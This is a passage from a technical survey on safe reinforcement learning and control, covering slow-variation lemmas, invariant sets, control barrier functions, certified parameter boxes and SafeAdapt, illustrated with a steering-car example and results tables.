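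In the steering example with uniform random wind, suppose the gain k falls by 0.01 at every step. Near k = 0.5, this bound on the lag is about 5% of the steady-state variance, so the system behaves almost as if the current policy had always been running. Near k = 0.1, the bound is more than twice the steady-state variance and hardly informative. The same rate of change can be slow for one policy and fast for another, because the effects of the past fade more slowly when a system is close to instability.

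One of their two learning algorithms makes small policy changes at every step and satisfies the sequential condition. The other makes abrupt changes but only rarely, about √T times on average in T steps, and spends a fixed number of steps resetting the system after each change. Both control average costs under normally distributed disturbances, so neither gives a hard limit on the state.

### The slow-variation lemma

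Hard limits need a different argument. Li, Das and Li (2020), in *Online Optimal Control with Affine Constraints*, prove that a learner stays within linear limits on its states and actions at every step, under any disturbances up to a known maximum size. They assume that the system is linear and that the learner knows it exactly.

Their argument starts from the form of the policy:

u(t) = −K x(t) + M₁ w(t−1) + M₂ w(t−2) + … + M_H w(t−H).

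The feedback K is fixed and stabilises the system. Learning changes only the matrices M₁ to M_H, which set the response to the last H disturbances. The agent can work out each disturbance afterwards by subtracting the predicted next state from the observed one.

This form has two advantages. Disturbances do not depend on the agent's policies, so changing how the agent responds to them cannot make the state grow without bound. If the policies A₁ and A₂ responded to the last disturbance instead of the state, alternating them would never take a coordinate beyond 0.3. The set of safe policies is also convex, so every policy on the straight line between two safe ones is safe. The halfway policy, which kept swapping the state's coordinates indefinitely, would in this form swap only the coordinates of the last disturbance.

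Changing the policy can push the state past a limit even if each policy would be safe on its own. The current state is a weighted sum of past disturbances, and the weights depend on all the policies of the last H steps. The learner checks whether the current policy would be safe if it had always been running, because checking every possible recent history would be awkward. This shortcut is valid if the policy changes by at most Δ per step (its variation budget) and every policy satisfies limits that are tighter than the real ones by a margin.

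In a 2021 version by Li and colleagues, the part of the margin that pays for policy change is

√(mnH) · Δ · D · w_max · κ κ_B / γ².

Here n and m are the numbers of state and action coordinates, w_max is the largest disturbance, D is the scale of the state limits, and κ_B is a bound on how strongly actions affect the state. The constants κ and γ describe how quickly the effect of a disturbance fades. After t steps, it is at most κ(1 − γ)^t times its original size. The γ² comes from adding up the influence of earlier policies. The policy from j steps ago differs from the current one by at most jΔ, and its influence is multiplied by (1 − γ)^(j−1). The sum of j(1 − γ)^(j−1) over all j is 1/γ², which is 4 when γ = 0.5 and 100 when γ = 0.1.

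For a worked case, fix the steering gain at 0.5 and let the agent learn an additional correction v:

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + v(t) + w(t), with v(t) = M₁ w(t−1) + M₂ w(t−2).

P, with (M₁, M₂) = (1, −0.75), and Q, with (−2, 0.75), are two deliberately clumsy policies. Under P, a gust of 0.1 moves the car to 0.1, the first correction takes it to 0.15, and the second returns it to 0. Under Q, the car goes from 0.1 to −0.15 and then to 0. Each policy's second correction cancels the displacement that remains after its first. With a new gust at every step, the car gets at most 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 from 0 under either policy, so both are safe if the limit is 0.3.

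If the agent switches from P to Q between the two corrections, Q's second correction adds to the remaining 0.075 instead of cancelling it, so the gust still contributes 0.15 and the worst position rises to 0.40. But if the agent moves from P to Q in ten equal steps, each gust leaves a tenth as much, 0.015, which then halves at every step. These remainders add up to at most 0.03, so the car stays within 0.28.

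The formula's bound is much more conservative. Each of the ten steps changes the pair (M₁, M₂) by √(3² + 1.5²)/10 ≈ 0.335, so the formula gives a margin of √2 × 0.335 × 0.1 / 0.25 ≈ 0.19, about six times the actual excess. The lemma also needs a margin for effects older than H steps. With H = 2, this second margin is 0.075, which exceeds the 0.05 available. Extending the memory to ten steps, with the extra responses set to zero, makes the second margin negligible but enlarges the first. The lemma then certifies the move if it takes at least 86 steps, although direct calculation shows that six are enough.

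The lemma proves that slow enough change is safe, but its formula can be a poor guide to how slow the change has to be. A designer with a small system could calculate this directly. The formula is more useful when there are too many coordinates and possible histories to do so.

The margin cannot be too large either, or no policy will satisfy the tightened limits. The proof therefore assumes that at least one fixed policy meets the original limits with room to spare. Li and colleagues illustrated the trade-off in a simulated building that had to stay between 22 and 26°C, with 30°C outside. They compared margins of 0.04 and 0.4, each over 1,000 runs. Both kept the temperature within the limits. The larger margin kept it further inside them but worsened performance.

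### Changing policy when the model is uncertain

The agent often has to estimate the system from data. The 2021 algorithm by Li and colleagues keeps a set of models that fit the data and accepts only policies that are safe for every model in the set. The algorithm needs further margins, one proportional to the possible error in the model and others proportional to the size of the random actions the agent adds to learn. Halving the error bound takes about four times as many exploratory steps.

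Slow change may not be safe when new data change the estimates. The old policy is in the set of policies that are safe under the old estimates, and the new policy is in the set that is safe under the new ones. Each set is convex, but a straight line between the two policies can leave both sets. More data usually shrink the error bound, but they also move the estimate, so the new set may not contain the old one.

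Their procedure, SafeTransit, takes a detour like the one through zero in the two-matrix example:

1. It chooses an intermediate policy that lies in both sets.
2. It moves from the old policy to the intermediate one in small steps. This takes at least as many steps as the new policy's memory, and more if the variation budget requires it.
3. It moves from the intermediate policy to the new one, again within the budget.

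Each leg of the path stays inside a single convex set, so the slow-variation argument applies to it. If the new set contains the old one, the old policy can serve as the intermediate policy, and the path becomes a straight line.

Li and colleagues prove that an intermediate policy always exists if the first set contains a policy with some slack and the margins never grow. The agent's actions always stay within their limits, and its states stay within theirs for all time with probability at least 1 − p, where the designer chooses p. The chances of failure at each update would normally add up without limit, as they did in the analysis by Mestres and colleagues. Li and colleagues instead allow a chance of p/(2e²) that the model set for episode e does not contain the true system. This chance shrinks with each episode, and its sum over infinitely many episodes is about 0.82p. Later estimates therefore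 have to meet a higher standard of confidence.

The agent must also start near the desired state, with an initial model set small enough that one known controller stabilises every system in it. If the set is too large but a safe policy is available, the agent can first run that policy to collect data and narrow the set. Errors that no model in the set can represent are a separate problem, of the same kind as environments that the model leaves out.

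### Nonlinear systems

In a nonlinear system the state is no longer a weighted sum of past disturbances, so the argument needs another way to express forgetting. *Online Adaptive Policy Selection in Time-Varying Systems* (Lin, Preiss and colleagues, 2022) uses a property called contractive perturbation. It concerns two copies of the system that start in different states, both within a given distance of zero, and follow the same slowly changing sequence of policies. The property holds if, after t steps, the gap between the copies is at most Cρ^t times the original gap, for some constant C and some ρ below 1.

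A second property, stability, requires that a system starting at zero stays within some radius under any slowly changing sequence of policies. Checking either property for every such sequence would be hard, but Lin and colleagues prove that checking fixed policies is enough. If both properties hold for every fixed policy, they also hold, with slightly worse constants, for all sequences whose steps are smaller than some positive size. The proof gives a formula for that size, which they describe as overly pessimistic for some systems. In a linear system, policies that respond to past disturbances need no limit on step size for these two properties, in line with the two-matrix example.

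The result makes substantial demands:

- The system, the policies and the costs must vary smoothly, with bounded slopes.
- The agent must start close enough to zero.
- Contraction must hold in a region more than C + 1 times as wide as the one that the system can reach from zero under a fixed policy.
- Every policy that the learner could choose must have both properties, and these policies must form a convex set of parameters.

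The last requirement excludes the two-matrix example. A₁ and A₂ are each contractive when held fixed, with C = 4 and ρ = ½. But any convex set that contains both matrices also contains their average, which swaps the coordinates and does not bring any two points closer together.

Lin and colleagues then bound the difference between the agent's cost at a given moment and the cost it would have had at that moment if it had used its current policy from the start. The bound is proportional to the learning rate divided by (1 − ρ)³, so a system with ρ = 0.99 needs a learning rate a thousand times smaller than one with ρ = 0.9 to get the same bound. The linear lemma has a similar factor, γ², but with a lower power.

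They also tested their learning algorithm on a simulated pendulum whose mass changed every 100 seconds. Its cost nearly matched that of a strong benchmark that recomputed its controller for each new mass, and was much lower when the disturbances followed a random walk. The experiment measured cost, though, and the theorem guarantees only that the state stays within a radius determined by the constants. To guarantee safety, a designer would have to show that all states within that radius are safe.

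The 2022 algorithm needs accurate information about how the system responds to actions. In a follow-up, *Online Policy Optimization in Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, Lin, Preiss and colleagues (2024) let the agent estimate an unknown part of the system while it learns. They show that errors in the estimate affect the policy in the same way as small extra changes to its parameters at each update. The total size of these changes is at most proportional to the total error, in both the estimated values and their slopes, along the path the agent actually takes. Errors about states the agent never visits therefore don't disrupt its learning. However, a poor estimate at the states it does visit can make the policy change faster than the learning rate suggests, so a designer who relies on a variation budget should allow for this extra change.

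### Slow change towards an unsafe policy

A limit on the rate of change controls what happens while the agent moves from one safe policy to the next. The sequence can still reach an unsafe policy, as it did at update 41 of the steering example. If each update were ten times smaller, this would happen at update 401 instead.

Once a policy is unsafe, changing it slowly can make things worse. Suppose the car is 0.2 from the middle of its lane when the gain drops to 0.09. If the gain returns to 0.5 after five steps, the wind can push the car no further than about 0.54 from the middle. If the gain stays at 0.09 for 23 steps, the wind can push the car out of the safe region.

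The theorems avoid this by assumption. Kreisselmeier's first condition applies to every matrix in the sequence, and Cohen and colleagues require every policy to be strongly stable. Lin and colleagues (2022) require every available policy to stabilise the system, which they list as a limitation. The 2020 algorithm by Li and colleagues instead enforces the requirement by moving the policy to the nearest point in the tightened safe set after each update. This keeps the learner away from unsafe policies however long it runs, but requires a model good enough to compute the set.

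## Invariant sets that survive changes of policy

The steering car becomes unsafe once its gain drops below 0.1, however slowly the gain changes. But as long as the gain stays between 0.1 and 1.9, it can change by any amount at each step, and a car that starts within 1 of the middle of its lane will stay within 1. This is because the interval from −1 to 1 is an invariant set for every gain in that range. A designer who finds such a set can replace the variation budget with a rule about which policies or actions the agent may use.

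### Invariant sets and the safe region

A set of states is positively invariant under a given policy if the system never leaves the set once inside. It is robust positively invariant if this holds under every allowed disturbance. A set is control invariant if every state in it has at least one action that keeps the next state in the set, and robust control invariant if the same action does so under every allowed disturbance. Control invariance guarantees that some policy keeps the system in the set, but the agent may be using a different one.

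The safe region need not be invariant in any of these senses. Suppose steering changes only the car's sideways speed, by at most 0.1 per step, and there is no wind. A car at 0.9 that is moving outwards at 0.3 per step is inside the safe region, but its next position is 1.2 however it steers. Stopping from that speed moves the car 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 further out, so it must start braking at 0.4 or earlier. The largest control invariant set contains only the states from which the car can still stop in time.

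Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, give the same reason for confining an agent to a stricter set than the safe region. But their formal definition requires only that some action lead to an allowed state at the next step. A car at 0.5 with a speed of 0.4 meets this requirement because it moves to 0.9, but it leaves the lane on the following step. For the stricter set to be invariant, the next state must also be in that set.

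Sometimes no robust control invariant set exists. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) considers the set of states from which an agent can stay within limits for k steps against any disturbance. This set shrinks as k grows, and its limit, if not empty, is the largest robust control invariant set. If the car in the original example could steer by at most 0.05 per step against a wind of 0.1, each extra step would remove 0.05 from each end of the interval, and at k = 20 the set would be empty.

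### The condition at the boundary

In continuous time, the system moves with velocity dx/dt = f(x). Take a smooth function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, such as h(x) = 1 − x² for the lane. As the system moves, h changes at the rate ḣ(x) = ∇h(x) · f(x). The set is invariant if and only if

ḣ(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

In words, the velocity at the boundary never points out of the set. Mitio Nagumo proved this in 1942, and Jean-Michel Bony and Haïm Brezis rediscovered it around 1970 (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019, *Control Barrier Functions*). The slope of h must be nonzero on the boundary, because otherwise ḣ would be zero there even for a system leaving the set.

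Keeping every solution in the set also requires a limit on how fast the velocity can change near the set. Nagumo's first theorem, as translated in Menner and Lavretsky (2024), *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, shows only that at least one solution stays in the set for a while, so he adds this limit to cover them all. Without it, a solution can leave. For example, dx/dt = 3x^(2/3) has zero velocity at x = 0, yet the solution x(t) = t³ starts there and leaves the set x ≤ 0.

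An agent that acts in discrete steps can leave the set without ever landing on its boundary, so a designer has to check every state in the set. For example, a policy might steer correctly at the edge of the lane but move a car in the middle 1.5 units sideways in one step, which takes it out of the lane. That policy would pass any test that checks only the boundary.

### Barrier certificates and control barrier functions

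A barrier certificate is a function B that proves that a system cannot get from its starting states to the unsafe ones. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use a version for discrete steps with three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- B(next state) ≤ λB(x) at every other state, for some λ between 0 and 1.

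If B(x) is at most zero, then λB(x) is too, and so is B at the next state. B therefore never becomes positive, and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

The next state depends on the policy, so a certificate may fail when the policy changes. A control barrier function leaves the action open. In continuous time, h is a control barrier function if every state has an action u with

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

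where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, this is Nagumo's condition. Inside the set, h may fall, but only at a limited rate that shrinks as the boundary gets closer. With α(h) = γh, for example, h falls no faster than exponentially and so never reaches zero. Outside the set, h is negative and the condition forces it to rise, so a system that noise has pushed out comes back.

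Earlier definitions required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set, so the car could never move further from the middle than it already was. Ames and colleagues show that the limited-rate condition removes this restriction. They also show that h satisfies the condition on any closed and bounded set that some policy keeps invariant, provided the slope of h does not vanish on the set's boundary.

The discrete counterpart is h(next state) ≥ λh(x), which is the certificate's third condition with B = −h.

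### One set for every policy in a class

In the running example, take any state between −1 and 1 and any gain k from 0.1 to 1.9. Then 1 − k lies between −0.9 and 0.9, so

|x(t+1)| ≤ |1 − k| · |x(t)| + 0.1 ≤ 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.

This calculation does not use the previous gain, so the guarantee holds whether the learner changes the gain slowly from 0.1 to 1.9 or alternates between the two values. The function B(x) = |x| − 1, with λ = 0.9, is a barrier certificate for every gain in the range. At k = 0.05, the guarantee fails because the wind can move the car from 1 to 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05.

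Narrowing the range of gains gives the designer more room for error:

| Allowed gains | Smallest common invariant band | Strongest wind for which −1 to 1 stays invariant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 to 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 to 1.9 | 2.0, outside the safe region | 0.05 |

Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, compute common invariant sets for systems with many coordinates. At each step, the next state is the current state multiplied by any matrix from a given family, plus any disturbance from a given set. The family can represent all the policies that a learner might use, in any order. Their procedure starts with the safe region and repeatedly removes every state that some matrix and disturbance would take outside the remaining set, until no more states need removing. If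 the safe region is convex and the family consists of all mixtures of a few extreme matrices, it is enough to check those extreme matrices.

For gains from 0.05 to 1.9, the first three rounds shrink the interval to 0.947, 0.892 and 0.834 on either side of zero, and after 14 rounds the interval is empty. At k = 0.05, a steady wind can push even a car in the middle of the lane out in 14 steps. In a two-dimensional test with four extreme matrices, Wang and Axehill's procedure stopped after five rounds, leaving a 24-sided polygon that covered about 81% of the safe square.

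The policies may have no common invariant set even if each has one of its own. The matrices A₁ and A₂ from the previous section are an example. Alternating them makes the state grow without limit, so no bounded set can be invariant under both.

### A new set for each policy

The designer can instead certify each policy on its own set, and allow a policy change only when the state is inside the next policy's set. In the running example, a gain k between 0 and 1 keeps the interval from −b to b invariant if b is at least 0.1/k. At update 41, no such interval fits in the safe region, so the designer rejects the update.

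The choice of set also matters when both policies are safe. Suppose the designer has certified k = 0.5 only on its narrowest band, from −0.2 to 0.2, and wants to return to it from k = 0.2. If the car is at 0.4, a steady wind of 0.08 holds it there while the gain is 0.2, so it may never enter the narrow band. But k = 0.5 also keeps the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 invariant, and certifying it on that interval lets the designer switch immediately.

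Policy A₁ keeps the rectangle |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 0.45 invariant, and A₂ does the same for |x₁| ≤ 0.45, |x₂| ≤ 1. The agent can therefore switch from A₁ to A₂ whenever |x₁| is at most 0.45. After two steps under A₁, |x₁| is at most 0.3, so holding each policy for two steps is always enough. An agent that checks the state can sometimes switch sooner than a fixed waiting time would allow.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, built an early learning algorithm on this idea. They use a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at a goal state and positive elsewhere. If v falls at every step from every state with v(x) ≤ c, those states form an invariant set and all lead to the goal. Starting with a policy known to be safe near the goal, the algorithm repeats four steps:

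1. It updates the policy using a statistical model of the system.
2. It finds the largest c for which v must fall under the new policy, whatever the true system within the model's confidence bounds.
3. It collects data where the model is most uncertain, choosing only states and actions that keep the system inside the set.
4. It refits the model.

If an update shrinks the set, the designer can go back to the previous policy. To cover infinitely many states, the algorithm checks a grid of them and requires v to fall at each grid point by an extra margin proportional to the grid spacing.

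In the simulation, a small neural network learned to balance a pendulum, starting from a model of it with too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified set was much larger and the pendulum had never fallen. The experiment used narrower confidence bounds than the theory requires, so its guarantee applied to each state separately rather than to all states together. The theory also assumes there is no disturbance, such as a steady wind, which would prevent v from continuing to fall near the goal.

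Nine years later, Lv and colleagues addressed a specification that changes after deployment because a new obstacle appears. Retraining the whole policy and its certificate takes too long, so they draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old policy and certificate outside it. Inside the box, they first try to repair only the certificate, then adjust it together with the policy, and retrain locally if both attempts fail.

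The system then passes between two certificates. It stays safe if, at every crossing state, the certificate it switches to is at most zero. Lv and colleagues use a stricter test, which compares the highest value after any crossing with λ times the lowest value before. Their method succeeded in every test, on four control tasks with five new obstacles, usually within tens of seconds. Full retraining failed in most cases and took 17 times as long when it worked. The repaired policies earned 16% less reward than the originals. The method requires a known model without random disturbances and a perception system that detects the obstacle.

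A certificate can also improve while the agent runs. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) starts with a barrier function that is only approximately correct. Until the set that function defines becomes control invariant, the method guarantees safety only for a limited time, which grows as refinement continues. After that, further refinement keeps the set control invariant.

### A constraint on actions

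Certifying every policy is unnecessary if the designer constrains the actions instead. For the car, take h(x) = 1 − |x|. Requiring the next value of h to be at least λh(x) under the strongest wind gives

|x + u| ≤ 0.9 − λ(1 − |x|).

With λ = 0, the constraint allows any action that would leave the car within 0.9 of the middle if there were no wind. At x = 1, the correction must be between −1.9 and −0.1. A policy with a gain of 0.05 proposes −0.05, and the constraint changes this to −0.1. Even the policy with a gain of zero, which originally let the car wander out of its lane, is now safe. It does nothing while the car is within 0.9 of the middle, and otherwise corrects only the excess.

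A larger λ makes the agent approach the boundary more gradually. In the middle of the lane, λ = 0 allows corrections of up to 0.9 and λ = 0.5 only up to 0.4. Both values keep the interval invariant however the policy changes, as long as a runtime monitor or similar mechanism enforces the constraint.

The difficulty is finding a set in which a permitted action always exists. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) defines the set through a backup policy instead of writing it down. The method starts with a small certified invariant set around a resting point. A state belongs to the larger set if simulating the backup policy from that state keeps the system in the safe region and brings it to the small set within a fixed time. For the car that can change only its speed, full braking is such a backup policy, and simulating it gives the sum 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1.

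Yun and colleagues train the backup policy to reach the small set quickly, which makes the larger set bigger. They then freeze the backup policy and train a second policy for the task. The final layer of the second policy's network moves each proposed action to the nearest permitted one. The learned part of the backup doesn't have to be certified separately, because the simulation checks it from each state. If it trains badly, the set is smaller but still invariant. The resulting policies stayed safe in every test and outperformed all the alternatives at keeping a vehicle in its lane and flying a simulated quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state. The guarantee assumes that the system is known exactly and has no disturbances.

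*Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) enlarges the certified resting set during operation by adding backup runs already certified. This lets the agent use more of the safe region without recalculating the whole set.

### When the policy changes the model's error

An agent with only an approximate model can measure the model's errors and add a safety margin to the barrier condition. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows that doing so can make a safe agent unsafe, because a margin that covers the model's errors under the old policy may not cover its errors under the new one.

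In their example, the safe set is x ≥ 0 and the model is dx/dt = u. The true system is dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so actions move x in the opposite direction from the model's prediction. The old policy always uses u = −0.3, which makes x rise, so every run is safe. In runs that start between 0 and 1 and last two units of time, the 90th percentile of the model's error is about 1.34. With that margin and a decay rate of 0.5, the barrier condition becomes u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. At x = 0.5, the new policy uses u = 1.09, and x falls at a rate of about 1.6. Every run now leaves the safe set, and a larger margin would make x fall faster.

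To prevent this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add a term for the change of policy. The next margin must be at least the measured error quantile plus a bound on how much the update can increase the error. A larger margin also changes the policy more, so the margin appears on both sides of this condition. Suppose that changing the margin by 1 changes the error by at most 0.2, the current margin is 1 and the measured quantile is 1.1. The next margin is then 1.125, because increasing the margin by 0.125 can add at most 0.025 to the error.

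Each new policy is then safe throughout an episode with at least the chosen probability, unless the calibration data are unusually misleading. The designer must know how sensitive the system is to a change of policy, and the general bound on this sensitivity grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The proof that the margins settle near a fixed value requires the sensitivity to be below one third. So although a common invariant set removes the need to limit policy change, the need returns when the model's error depends on the policy.

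Learning the error during operation can reduce the margin. In physical experiments with turbulent wind, *Neural Barriers* (2026) used a neural network to predict how the real motion differed from the model. With online learning alone, the predictions came close to the measured differences after about 35 seconds, and the controller became less conservative as data arrived. Starting with a partly trained network made the early motion steadier.

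Some methods learn the barrier as well as the model. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the probability that the agent leaves the set defined by a learned barrier. The bound applies to the real safe region only if the agent starts in the learned set and that set lies inside the safe region. Training the barrier on examples does not establish that the learned set lies inside the safe region, so the designer has to verify this separately.

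### High dimensions and lost performance

Checking a set on a grid soon becomes infeasible as coordinates are added. With 100 points per coordinate, two coordinates need 10,000 checks and ten need 10²⁰. Wang and Axehill's method represents sets by their flat faces instead of using a grid. In their timing tests, going from two to ten coordinates made three rounds only about 1.3 times slower, with the number of faces of the safe region held fixed. Going from one extreme matrix to six made them at least 50 times slower. For linear systems, the variety of policies can therefore increase computing time more than the number of coordinates does.

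Stopping such a calculation early doesn't give a usable answer because, as *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) points out, a set that is slightly too large is not invariant. The designer needs an inner approximation, which requires some margin to exist.

Backup policies avoid storing the whole set, and handling a ten-dimensional state is an advance over earlier provably safe learning, but a camera image has far more dimensions. Neural certificates can represent more complicated sets, but *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) cites the difficulty of finding a valid certificate as a reason to avoid barrier functions.

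A common set can also be too conservative, because it has to remain invariant under every order of policies, including orders the learner would never produce. For A₁ and A₂, this requirement rules out the whole class, even though switching every two steps is safe. A designer can reduce this conservatism by combining sets. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives conditions under which an agent can switch between barrier-based controllers and stay within the union of their sets. Constraining actions is usually less restrictive than requiring a common set, because it excludes a policy's unsafe actions without excluding the policy.

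### Requirements that are not sets of states

Invariance expresses the requirement that something bad never happens. Ames and colleagues contrast this with liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. A parked car stays in its lane but never reaches its destination. If learning gradually made the car less likely to move, its behaviour would drift, but checking that its position stays within an invariant set would not detect the change.

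Adding memory to the state lets us express some other requirements as sets. Under the requirement "at most three steps beyond 0.5 per trip", whether a position is allowed depends on earlier steps, so a set of positions can't express it. If the state also includes a count of the steps beyond 0.5, the requirement becomes the set of position-count pairs in which the count is at most three. The same method works for deadlines and limited fuel, but it adds coordinates to the state.

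Requirements about many runs at once are harder to handle with invariant sets. Whether a lending policy treats two groups equally depends on its decisions across all applicants, so no single state of the system can determine it. The same is true of a limit on how often a language model answers harmful requests. A designer could treat the probability distribution as the state, but it is infinite-dimensional unless the number of cases is finite. For such requirements, a bound on probabilities or a statistical test is usually more practical than an invariant set.

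## Certified regions of policies and re-verification after an update

The invariant sets in the previous section contain states. A designer can also certify a set of policy parameters, all of which give safe policies, and let the learner move freely inside it. The gains from 0.1 to 1.9 in the steering example form such a set. If update 41 would lower the gain to 0.09, the software sets it to 0.10 instead, and the car stays in its lane however many updates follow.

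A neural network has thousands of parameters or more, so a computer has to find the certified set. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calls this set a locally invariant domain and looks for one shaped like a box, with a lower and upper limit for each parameter. A box is a crude shape, but moving a policy back into it only requires clipping each parameter to its limits. The guarantee covers every policy in the box, so it doesn't depend on the algorithm or data that produced an update, even if someone chose the data to do harm.

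### Interval bound propagation

Certifying a box means showing that the network's output is acceptable for all of the infinitely many parameter settings inside it. Interval bound propagation does this by replacing each parameter with an interval and computing, layer by layer, the smallest and largest values each neuron could take. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that this takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once.

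Suppose a policy has one parameter, w, and computes h = max(0, w·s) from an observation s. Its score for braking is h, its score for coasting is 0.8h, and it takes the action with the higher score. At s = 1 and w = 2, the scores are 2 and 1.6, so it brakes.

| Box for w | Braking score | Coasting score | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.44 to 1.76 | Yes |
| 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.28 to 1.92 | No |

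In the first box, the lowest braking score beats the highest coasting score, so every policy brakes. In the second, the intervals overlap, so the method can't certify the box. But the policy brakes for every positive w, because the coasting score is always 80% of the braking score. The method misses this because it treats the two scores as varying independently. It certifies w only up to 0.22 either side of 2, although the true limit is 2. The method can therefore fail to certify a safe box, but it never certifies an unsafe one.

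This looseness grows with the depth and width of the network. Intervals in the early layers widen the intervals in every later layer, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the algorithm to give the early layers very narrow limits. In a deep network, the early layers may be effectively frozen, leaving only the last ones free to learn.

Their algorithm enlarges the box while a penalty keeps the worst-case performance inside it above the required level. The boxes that left the most room for the next task appeared early in the search, before the box reached its largest size. Later growth went mainly to parameters with little effect on the output. They therefore save several boxes during the search and clip each update to the nearest one, or to the one that works best on the new data.

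A learner that has to preserve several tasks must stay where all the tasks' certified boxes overlap, and this region can shrink but never grow as tasks accumulate. In image tests with a larger network, ResNet18, the whole network was trained on the first task but only its final layer was trained on later ones.

### SafeAdapt

Anisimov and colleagues apply the method to reinforcement learning in SafeAdapt. An updated policy may visit states that the old one never did, so SafeAdapt covers every state in which a mistake is possible:

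1. Engineers supply a rule that labels as unsafe any action that could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. The algorithm lists every critical state, meaning one with at least one unsafe action, and the safe actions available there.
2. It looks for the largest box, centred on the current parameters, in which interval bounds show that every policy chooses a safe action in every critical state.
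3. The agent learns a new task with any gradient-based algorithm, which clips the parameters back into the box after each step.

The engineers don't need to know the probabilities of all the next states, only a rule such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe". However, centring the box leaves out some safe policies. In the steering example, a box centred on k = 0.5 would run from 0.1 to 0.9, although gains up to 1.9 are safe.

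A policy's most probable action can change abruptly as the parameters change, so a gradient-based search can't use it directly. SafeAdapt uses the total probability of the safe actions instead. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability exceeds M/(1+M), the most probable action is safe. This is because the safe actions' average probability is above 1/(1+M), so at least one of them exceeds that value, while the unsafe actions have a total probability below 1/(1+M), so none of them can be the most probable.

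With one safe action, the threshold is 1/2, and with three it is 3/4. SafeAdapt applies the threshold for the largest M to every critical state. In a world with four possible moves, M is at most 3, so a total above 3/4 is always enough.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Below the threshold, the policy can switch to an unsafe action even when the total probability of the safe actions rises. For example, the threshold is 2/3 in a state with two safe actions and one unsafe action. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one has 0.40, the safe total is 0.60 and the policy picks a safe action. Changing the three probabilities to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 raises the safe total to 0.61, but the policy now picks the unsafe action because it is the most probable.

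The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, so the algorithm can list every critical state.
- Every critical state has at least one safe action.
- The starting policy exceeds the threshold in every critical state.
- The agent always takes its most probable action.

Under the second assumption, every safe state has an action that is certain to lead to another safe state, so the safe region is control invariant. The assumption fails for the car that is 0.9 from the middle of its lane and moving outwards at 0.3, because that car will leave the lane whatever it does. To use SafeAdapt there, the engineers would have to label as unsafe every state from which the car can no longer stop in time.

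Any policy that already picks a safe action in every critical state, without ties, can meet the third assumption. Lowering the temperature in the formula that turns scores into probabilities pushes the probability of the top action towards 1 without changing which action is on top.

The fourth excludes agents that sample their actions. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the common learning algorithm used in the tests, samples actions during training, so the guarantee does not cover the exploratory actions that produce the next update.

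The certificate also covers only the first task. Anisimov and colleagues guarantee that an agent would still be safe if it returned to the first task after learning a second, but not that it would be safe on the second.

### Tests on Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a small grid to a goal while avoiding holes in the ice. In Poisoned Apple, it collects good apples while avoiding poisoned ones. The second task in each world moves the holes or the apples. Anisimov and colleagues trained agents on the first task and then on the second, with ten random seeds, to compare SafeAdapt with plain fine-tuning and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method for reducing forgetting.

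EWC adds a penalty to the training objective:

(λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the original value of parameter i, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the parameter alters the policy's probabilities. Parameters that mattered little for the old task can change with little penalty. For small changes, the penalty is roughly λ times the KL divergence from the original policy, so EWC discourages total drift from that policy without setting a hard limit on it.

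For large changes, the penalty can be far too small. Suppose a policy brakes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the first task left θ at 5, where the sensitivity F is only 0.0066. If the second task lowers θ to 0, the probability of braking falls from 0.993 to 0.50. With λ = 1, the penalty for this change is 0.083, while the true KL divergence is 0.65. The penalty still uses the sensitivity at θ = 5, although the policy becomes much more sensitive as θ falls.

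| World and method | Critical states handled safely | Episodes safe on first task | Reward on first task | Reward on second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, plain | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, plain | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
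| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

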